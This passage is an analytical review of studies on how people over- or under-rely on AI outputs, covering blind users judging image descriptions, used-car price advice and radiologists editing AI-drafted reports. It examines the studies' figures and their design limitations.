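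Dey's interviewees dealt with this by asking a person about medical, financial and navigation questions. Participants in *Say It My Way* likewise wanted a sighted person or several AI tools to confirm a medication label. This is sensible, but Dey and colleagues point out that it requires people to know in advance which questions are risky. Asking what is in a jar can seem trivial, but an answer that fails to mention peanuts could harm someone with an allergy.

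People may also follow the policy less strictly than they describe. Participants in the diary study asked VisionPal about medicines and doses, and some may have had nobody else to ask. But they were different people from Dey's interviewees, and they may have confirmed the answers elsewhere.

Even when people suspect an error, they may blame the wrong cause. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) reports that participants often attributed minor errors to their own camera angle or lighting. Someone who does this might retake the photo and believe the second answer. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) cites research on blind and low-vision people using object recognisers. Among the outputs they believed were correct, they were almost as certain about the wrong ones as the right ones.

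Omissions are harder still to notice. In *Beyond Being Accurate* (Kim, Oskiper and colleagues, 2026), ten blind and low-vision people recreated 3D models in clay from spoken descriptions. Sighted researchers played the AI, using prepared scripts. The participants got a reasonable general impression of each model, but not enough detail to specify a change to it, because they didn't know which features to ask about. Similarly, an accurate description of Omar's bottle that left out a warning would give him no sign that the warning existed.

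### Showing where descriptions disagree

Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tried to make comparing models quicker. Their prototype sends a photo and a question to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet three times each, then presents the nine descriptions in three ways:

- A list gives all nine in full.
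- A "variation-aware description" merges them into one text that keeps every alternative. For Omar's bottle, it might read "100 mg (3 of 3 GPT, 2 of 3 Claude) or 200 mg (3 of 3 Gemini, 1 of 3 Claude)".
- A "variation summary" sorts the main points into agreements, disagreements and details that only one model mentioned.

Fifteen blind people, six of whom could perceive light, tested the prototype. All of them regularly used such tools. The prompts and descriptions were in English. Chen and colleagues chose nine difficult images, including a map, a chart and a photo of a medicine. Participants had up to four minutes per image to point out anything unreliable, meaning false, speculative or a matter of opinion. Each participant received a single description for three images, the list for another three, and the merged description and summary together for the remaining three, so each display was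 used 45 times.

| | Single description | List of nine | Merged description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative claims flagged | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Opinions flagged | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Correct claims flagged by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Irrelevant comments | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 101 | 118 |
| Average reliability rating (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

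In the headline result, people identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims with the merged description and summary as with a single description. This figure is 118 divided by 24, so it includes the mistaken flags and the irrelevant comment. The number of false and speculative claims that people correctly flagged rose from 18 to 91, or about fivefold. The number of correctly flagged false claims alone rose ninefold, but from only seven.

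People also rejected more correct claims with the merged display. They mistakenly flagged 13, or roughly one for every three or four viewings, compared with five, or roughly one for every nine viewings, with a single description. One participant doubted a correct detail about Romania on the map because only some of the models had mentioned it. But mistaken flags fell from 21% of all flags to 11%, so a flag was more likely to be justified.

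The researchers counted flags without dividing by the number of claims that people could have flagged, so none of these figures is a rate of overreliance or underreliance. Nine descriptions contain more true and false claims than one does. Suppose a single description has two errors and a user spots one, while nine descriptions have ten errors in total and the user spots five. The user has found five times as many errors in the nine descriptions, but half of the errors in both cases. Some of the 4.9-fold rise probably came from users having more claims to flag.

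The display changed how people looked for errors. With the merged description and summary, they identified about 95% of the claims they flagged by noticing inconsistencies. With a single description, they mostly flagged claims that lacked detail, and sometimes claims that were hedged. One participant thought the description of a chart about Taylor Swift's albums was very reliable because it contained no phrases like "perhaps", although that image's descriptions were among those with the most factual errors.

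Omar needs to catch the mistakes in the description that he would otherwise act on. To test whether people catch such mistakes, researchers could give them one description with known errors, show half of them how far the other eight descriptions agree, and ask everyone whether they believe each claim. This would measure the share of false claims accepted and the share of true claims rejected in each group.

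Comparing the models' descriptions also can't reveal a mistake that all the models make. If all three misread "200 mg" as "100 mg", the summary will list the wrong dose under agreements. One participant said she felt "pretty secure" about the points the models agreed on, so the display could make people more confident in shared errors than a single description would.

The lower reliability ratings were reasonable for these images, which Chen and colleagues had picked because models were likely to describe them inconsistently. But the study had no easy images for comparison, so we can't tell whether people became better at judging reliability or just more suspicious. People who are more suspicious might reject good descriptions of ordinary photos.

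Listening to nine descriptions through a screen reader is tiring, and 13 of the 15 participants said the list contained too much information. Eleven liked the summary best. The merged display seems better than the list, since people using it flagged slightly more claims and made fewer mistaken flags. But most of the increase in flagged claims came from having several descriptions in any form.

### Judging a model's answers without the picture

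*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a number could help people decide when to believe a vision-language model. The model answers a question about a picture and explains its answer, and other programs score the explanation in two ways.

Visual fidelity measures whether the explanation matches the picture. GPT-4o turns the details in the explanation into yes-or-no questions, then looks at the picture and answers them:

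visual fidelity = questions answered "yes" ÷ all questions

Contrastiveness measures whether the explanation rules out other answers. A program hides the possible answers wherever they appear in the explanation, and another model estimates how strongly the remaining text supports each one:

contrastiveness = support for the model's answer ÷ total support for all possible answers

In one example, a model answered "noon" for a photo when the correct answer was "afternoon." Its explanation mentioned a clock without giving the time on it, and shadows that supposedly showed the sun at its highest. GPT-4o confirmed only half the details, so visual fidelity was 0.50. The explanation supported "noon" at 0.98 and "afternoon" at 0.72, with almost no support for the other options, which gives a contrastiveness of about 0.57. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.29, which is a good reason to doubt the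 answer.

He and colleagues used 100 questions from each of two English-language collections. A-OKVQA's multiple-choice questions about photographs require some general knowledge. VizWiz has photographs that blind people took and the questions they asked about them. The answers came from LLaVA, a small open model, and half of the answers in each set were wrong.

Participants saw the question, the answer and the explanation, but not the picture. They judged the answer correct or incorrect, or said they were unsure. They gained 10 cents for each right judgement and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. For each collection, 30 people in each condition judged ten answers each, making 300 judgements per condition. The table gives results for A-OKVQA.

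| What people saw with the explanation | Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | Right answers rejected (underreliance) | Unsure | Accuracy when not unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 60.7% | 14.0% | 8.7% | 59.1% |
| A random score | 50.7% | 18.0% | 14.3% | 59.9% |
| Visual fidelity | 58.7% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 62.9% |
| Contrastiveness | 56.7% | 8.7% | 9.0% | 64.1% |
| Both scores | 48.7% | 11.3% | 10.7% | 66.4% |
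| The two scores multiplied | 45.3% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 70.2% |

Compared with no score, the multiplied score reduced overreliance by 15.4 percentage points and underreliance by 5.3, and it raised accuracy by 11.1. Remedies rarely reduce both mistakes, because most warnings just make people more cautious. Even with the score, people accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

The random score contained no information about the answer, yet it reduced overreliance by 10 points, perhaps because seeing any number reminded people that the model could be wrong. The multiplied score reduced overreliance by only 5.4 points more, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 150 judgements of wrong answers in each condition.

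The multiplied score's advantage over the random score is clearer for right answers. People wrongly rejected 18.0% of them with the random score and 8.7% with the multiplied one. Compared with a meaningless score, an informative one may therefore help mainly by leading people to keep more right answers, though He and colleagues emphasise the drop in overreliance. Underreliance also matters more when the model is accurate. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90 times in 100, those with no score would accept about six wrong answers and reject about 13 right ones. Those with the multiplied score would accept between four and five wrong answers and reject about eight right ones.

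The VizWiz results are closer to Omar's situation but weaker. The study by He and colleagues tested only visual fidelity on VizWiz. Showing the fidelity score as a number reduced overreliance from 55.3% to 44.7% and left underreliance almost unchanged, at about 20%. The study did not test a random score on VizWiz, but a random score reduced overreliance by 10 points on A-OKVQA, so a meaningless number might have done about as well. When people instead saw which details the checker could and couldn't confirm, overreliance fell to 42.0% and underreliance to 13.3%. This format also seems more useful in practice, because Omar could tell whether the unconfirmed detail was the dose or the colour of the cap.

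The scores may not work as well with stronger models on blind people's photos. When GPT-4o answered the VizWiz questions, its wrong answers had slightly higher multiplied scores on average than its right ones. He et al. attribute much of this to the answer key. An expert checked 20 of GPT-4o's answers that were marked wrong but had high visual fidelity, and found 12 acceptable. One was "downtown Toronto", where the key had something like "tall buildings". The explanation is reasonable, but it means nobody yet knows how well the scores identify the real mistakes of a model like GPT-4o on these photos.

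Another practical problem with contrastiveness is that scoring it requires a list of possible answers, which someone who asks what is in a bottle doesn't supply. For VizWiz, He and colleagues used GPT-4o to generate plausible wrong answers, so the score depends on how good those wrong answers are.

### Whether sighted people can stand in for blind users

He and colleagues recruited native English speakers in the United States with university degrees. They did not seek out blind people, so their participants were probably nearly all sighted. Hiding the picture allowed the researchers to collect thousands of judgements cheaply, but it recreates only one part of a blind person's situation.

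Blind users often know things about the scene that He's participants didn't. Omar took the photo, is holding the bottle and may remember buying it. A participant in Chen's study said he could feel whether a bottle was square or round and would distrust a model that got this wrong. Regular users also learn which mistakes to expect. Two of Chen's participants distrusted the numbers on the map because they knew models often got numbers wrong. These advantages would tend to make blind users better at rejecting wrong answers.

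Other differences could make them worse. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which blind people were more likely than sighted evaluators to find models' answers plausible. Many blind people also listen to answers through a screen reader, and González and colleagues found that listeners made fewer correct decisions than readers when the evidence was long. Participants in He's study read the explanations on a screen, and a timer made sure they took long enough.

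The consequences of a mistake were different too. A participant who wrongly doubted an answer lost 10 cents. If Omar wrongly doubts one, he might wait an hour for a neighbour to read the label, or be unable to take his medicine on time, so he has more reason to accept a doubtful answer. But he also has far more reason than the participants did to be careful about a dose.

Since these differences work in both directions, the 45.3% overreliance rate isn't even a rough estimate for blind users. The comparison between displays is more likely to hold for them. If a random number makes sighted people more cautious without making them more accurate, it may well have the same effect on blind people. Researchers could sensibly use sighted participants to rule out displays that don't work, then test the rest with blind people.

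Researchers could also fairly easily test how well sighted people substitute for blind people in these studies. They could give the same 100 VizWiz questions to blind participants using screen readers, to sighted people listening to the same audio, and to sighted people reading. Comparing the two sighted groups would show the effect of listening. Any gap between the blind and sighted listeners would reflect experience and other differences between the groups. This test wouldn't capture what people know about photos they took themselves. Capturing that would require something closer to the diary study, with researchers recording what each person did after every answer.

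### Blind users in other languages

Nearly all this evidence comes from people using English in the United States, although some of Alharbi's interviewees had run into errors with text in other languages and with culturally specific objects. Alharbi and colleagues cite estimates that commercial software recognised 99% of printed English text but less than 75% of printed Arabic. Those figures predate the newest models, and the gap has probably narrowed.

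If apps still read Arabic less accurately than English, they will misread more labels for a blind person in Cairo than for one in Chicago. Comparing answers from different apps would also catch fewer errors if all the apps often misread the same script. Researchers could measure both effects by photographing the same medicines in Arabic and English packaging, giving the photos to several apps, and having blind bilingual people decide which answers to act on and which to check.

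## Advice that combines a photograph with written data

Someone buying a used car online can check an AI system's advice against the photographs and the listed mileage. But if the system gives only one combined verdict, the buyer doesn't know whether the photographs and the written data supported the same conclusion. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested whether showing people if the two assessments agree helps them decide when to follow the advice. People followed it more often when they could see that the assessments agreed, although the advice was no more likely to be right in those cases.

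### How the experiment worked

The 240 participants lived in Germany or Austria, spoke fluent German and had experience buying or evaluating used cars, but none were dealers. Each judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. They saw photographs, specifications such as mileage and registration year, and a verdict from an AI system. Three car experts had decided the correct answers without seeing the system's advice.

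The advice came from OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1, and the whole study was in German. Mishra and colleagues asked the model about each car three times: once with the price and up to four photographs, once with the price and the specifications, and once with everything. Each time, it answered "reasonable" or "overpriced" and gave a short explanation. The overall verdict was the model's answer to the third request and was not calculated from the other two answers.

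The researchers varied two features of the display independently (a 2×2 design). Half the participants saw only the overall verdict, while the other half also saw the separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications. Within each half, 60 people got explanations and 60 didn't. In an invented example, someone shown both the separate verdicts and the explanations sees "reasonable" from the photographs because the paint looks undamaged, "overpriced" from the specifications because the mileage is high, and "overpriced" overall.

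Each person judged 16 cars. The photo-based and specification-based verdicts matched for eight of them and differed for the other eight. People who saw only the overall verdict judged the same mix of cars but did not know for which ones the two verdicts matched.

### Why agreement carried no information

Normally, a system might be more accurate when its assessments agree, perhaps because those cases are easier. Researchers who saw people follow the advice more often in such cases couldn't tell whether people were responding to the agreement or to the quality of the advice. Mishra and colleagues therefore selected 64 cars so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. Each person's 16 cars followed the same pattern:

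| | Overall verdict right | Overall verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments agree | 6 cars | 2 cars |
| Assessments disagree | 6 cars | 2 cars |

Someone who followed the advice on all eight cars where the assessments agreed would accept six right verdicts and two wrong ones. They would do just as well by following it only where the assessments disagreed, and on average as well by following it on eight cars picked at random. Relying on agreement could therefore make people accept more advice without helping them tell right advice from wrong.

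The control made the system equally accurate on both sets of cars, but the sets contained different cars. People who couldn't see the separate assessments still rejected 46.2% of wrong verdicts when the assessments disagreed and 37.5% when they agreed. The errors may have been easier to spot when the assessments disagreed, but each set had only eight cars with a wrong verdict, so the difference could be due to chance. The difference between sets doesn't undermine the comparison between displays, because every group judged cars from the same pool.

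### How the displays affected decisions

| | Overall verdict only | With separate assessments | With explanation | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 63.1% | 63.9% | 66.9% |
| Wrong advice accepted (overreliance) | 56% | 64% | 60% | 65% |
| Right advice rejected (underreliance) | 32% | 28% | 28% | 23% |

Mishra and colleagues use the share of correct decisions as their main measure of appropriate reliance. That measure favors frequent acceptance, because someone who accepted every verdict would be right 75% of the time, more often than any of the four groups. The other two rows are more informative. The group with the fullest display made the most correct decisions because it rejected correct advice less often than the other groups, but it also accepted wrong advice most often.

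The researchers registered four predictions before the experiment. An odds ratio above 1 means the result went in the predicted direction. In the second and fourth rows, the ratio compares the size of an effect in two situations.

| Prediction | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | One-sided P value |
|---|---|---|
| Separate assessments increase correct decisions | 1.11 (0.96 to 1.28) | 0.074 |
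| Separate assessments help more when they disagree | 0.84 (0.63 to 1.12) | 0.885 |
| Explanations increase correct decisions | 1.16 (1.00 to 1.33) | 0.025 |
| Separate assessments help more with explanations | 1.08 (0.81 to 1.44) | 0.304 |

Only the result for explanations supported its prediction at the usual 0.05 significance level. The result for separate assessments narrowly missed that level, and the estimate for disagreement was in the opposite direction to the prediction.

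The results for explanations and separate assessments are closer than "significant" and "not significant" suggest. Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.9 percentage points and separate assessments by 2.2, and the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 3.7 points or more. The tests were one-sided, so they could detect only improvement. Two-sided tests, which most researchers use, would give P values of about 0.05 for explanations and 0.15 for separate assessments. The result for explanations would not be significant after a standard correction for testing four predictions. This is weak evidence that explanations work, and hardly any that they work better than separate assessments.

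Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, a significant change, and acceptance of wrong advice from 60.0% to 62.3%, which was not significant. The two increases didn't differ significantly from each other, and Mishra and colleagues warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. In Kim's experiment in written English, explanations also made people agree more often with both right and wrong answers.

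Separate assessments significantly increased acceptance of both right advice (from 69.8% to 74.7%) and wrong advice (from 58.1% to 64.2%). Nearly all of the increase came from the cars where the assessments agreed. Each cell in the next table gives the figure without the separate assessments, then with them.

| | Assessments agree | Assessments disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 70.8% → 80.0% | 68.8% → 69.4% |
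| Wrong advice accepted (overreliance) | 62.5% → 75.0% | 53.8% → 53.3% |
| Correct decisions | 62.5% → 66.3% | 63.2% → 63.7% |

The rate at which people accepted wrong advice rose by more than the rate at which they accepted right advice, but they still made more correct decisions because most of the advice was right. Among 100 cars where the assessments agreed, 75 verdicts were right and 25 were wrong. Showing people that the assessments agreed led them to accept about seven more right verdicts and three more wrong ones, a net gain of about four correct decisions. If people behaved the same way with a less accurate system, the gain would disappear once its accuracy fell below about 58%.

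Showing people the separate assessments made almost no difference when the assessments disagreed. People may not have known what a disagreement meant, since nothing on the screen explained it. Each separate explanation covered only its own evidence, and Mishra and colleagues had barred the overall explanation from using language that would reveal a conflict. The photo-based verdict also tended to be "reasonable", so people may have learned to ignore it when the verdict based on the specifications differed. Or they may not have looked at the separate verdicts at all, since the researchers didn't track whether they did.

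As in Kim's experiment, nobody answered before seeing the AI's verdict, so the differences between groups are more reliable than the levels.

### When following agreement is sensible

In everyday life, agreement usually does mean something. If two mechanics inspect a car separately and both call it overpriced, a buyer has good reason to listen. Suppose each assessment is right with probability p, there are only two possible answers, and the errors are independent. Then:

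chance that an agreed answer is right = p² ÷ (p² + (1 − p)²)

If two assessments of a yes-or-no question are each right 75% of the time and their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 90% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, they always agree, and the answer is still right only 75% of the time. How much agreement raises the chance that an answer is right depends on where a system falls between these extremes.

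Two answers from the same model may well share mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed models' answers to graduate-level science questions, with each model answering each question 50 times. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question matched, the most common answer was wrong 48% of the time. The car assessments were probably more independent than these repeated answers, because they used different evidence. Using two models might not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models share more errors when they come from the same developer. However, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that models judging other models' answers were about as correlated across providers as within one.

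There is good evidence that conflict between modalities can be a useful warning of errors in a system built to measure it. Usama and Jung (2026), in *Evidential Multimodal Transformers with Dempster-Shafer Fusion for Emotion Recognition*, trained a system to recognise emotions from sources such as speech and text, and to calculate how much those sources conflicted. Reviewing the 20% of cases flagged by the conflict score would catch 80% of the system's errors, which means errors were 16 times as common among the flagged cases as among the rest.

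In *Words Speak Louder?*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that judged speakers' feelings from their words, voices and faces. It was right in 90% to 98% of cases where these agreed and 17% to 59% where they conflicted. But they counted a case as agreement only if the words, voice and face all pointed to the right answer, and as conflict only if the words pointed to the wrong one. A user who doesn't know the answer can't sort cases this way, and would find the model less accurate when the three agree, and more accurate when they conflict, than these figures suggest.

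Disagreement can also arise for reasons that don't justify rejecting the advice. *Mixed Signals* (Srikanth, Chen and Hirschberg, 2025) found that models that detect empathy often disagreed where human annotators were also unsure, so a person who overrides the model in such cases may do no better. Some disagreement may come only from the format. In *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025), even the most consistent model tested answered about 9% of questions inconsistently when the same content came as text, as an image or as a mixture.

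People can benefit from following advisers who agree when agreement signals accuracy. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, ran an experiment in Japanese with 348 people, who predicted things like whether a stranger earned over $50,000. Participants got advice from panels of simple statistical models, each right 70% of the time, with explanations by GPT-4o. Unanimous panels were more accurate than split ones. When the majority of a three-model panel was right, people switched to its answer 54% to 90% of the time, depending on the task, if the panel was unanimous, and 31% to 46% of the time if it was split.

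But people also found mistakes harder to resist when the advisers were unanimous. Those who had started with the right answer kept it only 21% to 42% of the time when all three advisers were wrong, compared with 60% to 75% when two were. This drawback may be acceptable if unanimous panels are rarely wrong. All the advisers used the same written profile, so the experiment is evidence about how people respond to agreement between advisers, not to agreement between a photograph and a table of data.

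The car experiment shows that people will treat agreement as a reason to accept advice before they have any evidence that it is one. This isn't proof that following agreement is foolish. Mishra and colleagues made agreement uninformative without telling participants and never revealed the right answers, so nobody could have found out.

The experiment also can't show how people would respond after months with a system whose disagreements actually predicted errors. Without feedback, new users would probably behave much as these participants did. Suppose the system were right 90% of the time when its assessments agreed and 60% when they disagreed. With the acceptance rates from the experiment, showing the assessments would raise correct decisions by about 3.8 percentage points instead of 2.2. Users would still accept three quarters of the wrong verdicts when the assessments agreed, but there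 would be far fewer such verdicts.

### Three proposals for better displays

Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, telling users what a conflict means for the system's reliability, and explaining the conflict itself. They did not test any of these suggestions.

Showing the assessments only when they conflict would avoid the rise in overreliance that came from visible agreement. But in this experiment it would also have lost most of the gain in correct decisions, because the display barely helped with the cars where the assessments disagreed. On these figures, the change would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong verdict was more than about twice as harmful as rejecting a right one. Users might also work out that a missing display means agreement, which could increase overreliance again.

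Participants saw a conflict for half their cars, so people might pay more attention to conflicts if they were shown less often. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) provides slight support for this. In one of its experiments, with 336 people, those who asked for second opinions on an AI's advice seemed to overrely less without underrelying more, but only when the second opinions agreed with the AI fairly often. This comparison included only people who chose to ask, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison of everyone in each group.

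The evidence better supports telling users what a conflict means, provided the message is true. In the experiment by He and colleagues, a score that tracked accuracy reduced both overreliance and underreliance among people who couldn't see the picture. On a scale from 0 to 1, that score averaged 0.32 higher for right answers than for wrong ones, whereas agreement between the car assessments had no link to accuracy. A company could check whether its system's conflicts predict errors by running it on cars whose fair prices experts have already judged. If conflicts do predict errors, the display could give the error rate, such as "when these assessments disagree, the overall verdict is wrong four times in ten". A random score also reduced overreliance in He's experiment, so a fair test would compare the true warning with a meaningless one.

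Explaining the conflict might mean telling the buyer, "The bodywork looks good for the price, but the mileage is unusually high." The buyer could check both points against the listing and decide which matters more. *Dissenting Explanations* (Reingold, Shen and Talati, 2023) reports the nearest evidence, an experiment in which 178 people tried to identify fake hotel reviews with advice from a model. Some people saw highlighted words supporting the model's verdict, and others also saw words supporting a second model's opposite verdict. People who saw both sets of words accepted wrong advice significantly less often, and their accuracy was not significantly lower.

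That is encouraging, but if accuracy really stayed the same while people accepted wrong advice less often, they must also have rejected correct advice more often. The two sets of highlighted words supported opposite answers without showing why the models differed. An experiment on the third proposal would need to compare that kind of display with a direct explanation of the conflict, including both cases where the overall verdict is right and cases where it is wrong.

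## Radiologists working with generated reports and explanations

Radiologists can check a model's description of a scan against the scan itself, whereas a blind person asking about a medicine bottle has only the description. But checking every statement can take nearly as long as reading the scan unaided, so a radiologist who hopes to save time has to accept some of the model's output without much checking.

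### Experiments with simpler AI advice

The best-known experiment on this problem is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which didn't involve a language model. Radiologists were shown suggestions from a supposed AI system and rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. They rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, that share fell to 20% among the 11 inexperienced radiologists, 25% among the 11 with moderate experience and 46% among the five with the most.

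Nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much of this drop came from the wrong advice. The right suggestions probably raised the 80% figures, and radiologists would have misclassified some of the images that came with wrong suggestions even without the advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* also points out that no patient's care depended on these ratings.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) with and without AI. Some scans showed a harmless feature that the AI had marked as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it, while the most experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each group seems to have had only three readers, so this is weak evidence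 that experience fully protects readers from being misled by the AI.

Missing a problem because the AI didn't flag it may be just as serious. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an eye-tracking study of ten British breast-screening readers. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI missed was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. A drafted report that leaves out a tumour could have the same effect.

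Radiologists can accept some of an AI system's mistakes and still find more cancers overall if the system is usually right. The same review reports a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, in which radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading.

### A diagnosis, a list or a chain of reasoning

A language model can also give reasons for its diagnosis. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether the form of those reasons matters. In late 2025, 101 radiologists in the United States diagnosed 20 patients online with free-text answers. Each case had a description of about 55 words and one or two CT or MRI images from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz.

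GPT-4 received the same images and descriptions. Because it always had the descriptions, the results don't show how much the images contributed to its diagnoses.

Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or to see GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. The first gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation, the second listed five possible diagnoses with short justifications, and the third explained one diagnosis step by step. The ranges in the table's last two rows cover advice with correct and incorrect explanations.

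| | Diagnosis only | Five possibilities | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| GPT-4's first diagnosis right | 15 of 20 cases | 13 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Accuracy gain over working alone, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |
| Right first diagnosis accepted | 81% to 90% | 75% to 88% | 91% to 94% |
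| Wrong first diagnosis accepted (overreliance) | 25% to 31% | 63% to 80% | 30% |

Only step-by-step reasoning significantly improved accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. But radiologists accepted about 30% of wrong diagnoses whether they saw the reasoning or only the diagnosis, so only the comparison with the list supports this conclusion.

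The reasoning seems to have helped mainly in the cases GPT-4 got right. Radiologists accepted about 92% of correct diagnoses with reasoning and 89% without it, as calculated from the published percentages. GPT-4 was also right in one more case when it reasoned step by step. These two differences together account for the whole 7.2-point gap in accuracy between the groups.

Radiologists accepted 94% of correct diagnoses that came with an incorrect explanation and 91% of those that came with a correct one. This suggests that they weren't checking the reasoning steps, since incorrect reasoning should have led some of them to reject the diagnosis.

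The list's high overreliance rate is also less certain than it looks. GPT-4 produced new answers for each format, so the three groups saw different mistakes, from only four to seven cases. The mistakes in the lists may have been more believable. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning format no longer had a significant advantage. They note that this removed cases where the advice could have made the most difference. Presenting the same wrong diagnosis in all three formats would compare them more fairly.

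Some radiologists would have reached GPT-4's wrong diagnoses without seeing them. In the Madrid experiment, doctors matched the assistant's wrong suggestion 40% of the time when they couldn't see it. The radiologists who worked alone in Spitzer's experiment could provide a similar comparison, which someone could calculate from the public data.

GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so accepting all its advice would have been a good policy for this quiz. It may be a bad policy in a hospital, where someone has to find the relevant slice in a CT scan that can have hundreds.

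### Editing a drafted report

Radiologists normally dictate a report after reading a scan. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025), radiologists at a 12-hospital network in the Chicago area could start from a draft instead. A model built for this task generated the draft from the X-ray, an earlier X-ray and details such as the reason for the examination. The draft appeared in the radiologists' usual software within seconds, and they edited it before signing.

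Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 reports written with drafts to 11,980 that the same radiologists had written before using them. The average time per report fell 15.5%, from 189 to 160 seconds. Radiologists who didn't use the drafts became no faster over the same period, so a general speed-up doesn't explain the difference.

Other radiologists then reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as drafts. They found no significant difference in accuracy between the two kinds. Radiologists later added corrections to 17 of the reports written with drafts and 16 of the others.

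This is good evidence that average quality didn't fall much, but weak evidence about overreliance. Huang and colleagues didn't establish which drafts contained clinical errors, so they couldn't calculate what share of those errors the radiologists accepted. Suppose 20 of the 400 drafts in the review had a serious error and the radiologists accepted five of those errors. If the drafts also drew their attention to five problems they would otherwise have missed, the reports written with and without drafts would look equally good, even though the radiologists had accepted a quarter of the serious errors.

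The radiologists' edits typically amounted to 31% of a draft's words for chest X-rays and 63% for other X-rays. They clearly weren't signing every draft unread, but many of the edits may have been stylistic.

Because the study wasn't randomised, the reports with drafts may also have differed from the earlier ones in other ways. Radiologists could choose whether to use a draft. If they used drafts mainly for simple X-rays, or ignored drafts that looked poor, the results would be better than if they had used every draft.

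Using the final report as the correct answer can also hide errors that the draft caused. Huang and colleagues tested whether the drafts could identify patients who urgently needed attention for a collapsed lung. Radiologists' final reports contained 33 such cases, and the system had flagged 24 of them. A collapsed lung that both the draft and the radiologist missed wouldn't be among the 33, so the draft would count as correct even if it had caused the radiologist to miss it.

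*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) avoided some of these problems by planting errors. The researchers used GPT-4 to turn existing reports on 20 chest CT scans into drafts, half of which contained one to three errors. Three readers edited either a draft or the usual template, which describes a normal scan. Median time was 435 seconds with the drafts and 573 seconds with the template. An independent radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report with the drafts and 0.38 with the template, but the difference was not statistically significant.

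The experiment was far too small to show that readers catch planted errors reliably. The readers completed only 30 reports with drafts, and about half of those drafts contained errors. Acosta and colleagues counted all the errors in the finished reports but didn't measure what share of the planted errors remained. The screen highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, which may have helped readers notice invented ones, but it couldn't highlight a finding the draft had left out. Four of the seven researchers worked part-time for a radiology AI company.

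A model can also suggest the next few words as the radiologist writes. *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting* (Pellegrini, Özsoy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three radiologists in Munich and 50 chest X-rays. The radiologists accepted 59% of suggestions and spent 7.8% less time writing, though the saving was not statistically significant. The one who accepted the most saved 27%, while the one who accepted the fewest took slightly longer than without the tool.

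This gives busy radiologists a reason to accept more suggestions, but Pellegrini and colleagues didn't report how many of the accepted suggestions were wrong. They judged quality with software that compared each report with the original. The original reports came from an American dataset in English, so the Munich radiologists were probably writing in a second language. In German, they might save less time and spot odd suggestions more easily.

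Newer drafting systems may well reduce mistakes overall. *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes an evaluation of a commercial system on more than 20,000 CT scans and chest X-rays, in which clinicians made significantly fewer major errors when they used drafts. A hospital should give that result a lot of weight, but it still needs to know which of the system's mistakes its radiologists are likely to miss, because those are the ones that reach patients.

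### How seldom researchers count the errors people catch

*Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) reviewed 101 peer-reviewed studies of models that generate reports from medical images or help clinicians write them. In 66 studies, the model produced its output without a clinician's involvement. Only 15 had clinicians work with the model's text as they drafted a report.

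Only 36 of the 101 studies reported any clinically relevant human judgement, safety result or effect on work. Many studies relied on scores for how closely the wording of a generated report matched that of a reference report. Such a score may hardly change if a report puts a collapsed lung on the left instead of the right. The review judged none of the studies to have a low risk of bias.

The review's list of outcomes covers errors in reports, experts' approval, time and editing, but not the share of a draft's errors that clinicians catch. In one study it describes, radiologists spent 18.3 seconds editing a model's summary of a scan, compared with 12.2 seconds editing one written by a radiologist. The review treats this as extra work, but some of the time may have gone into catching mistakes.

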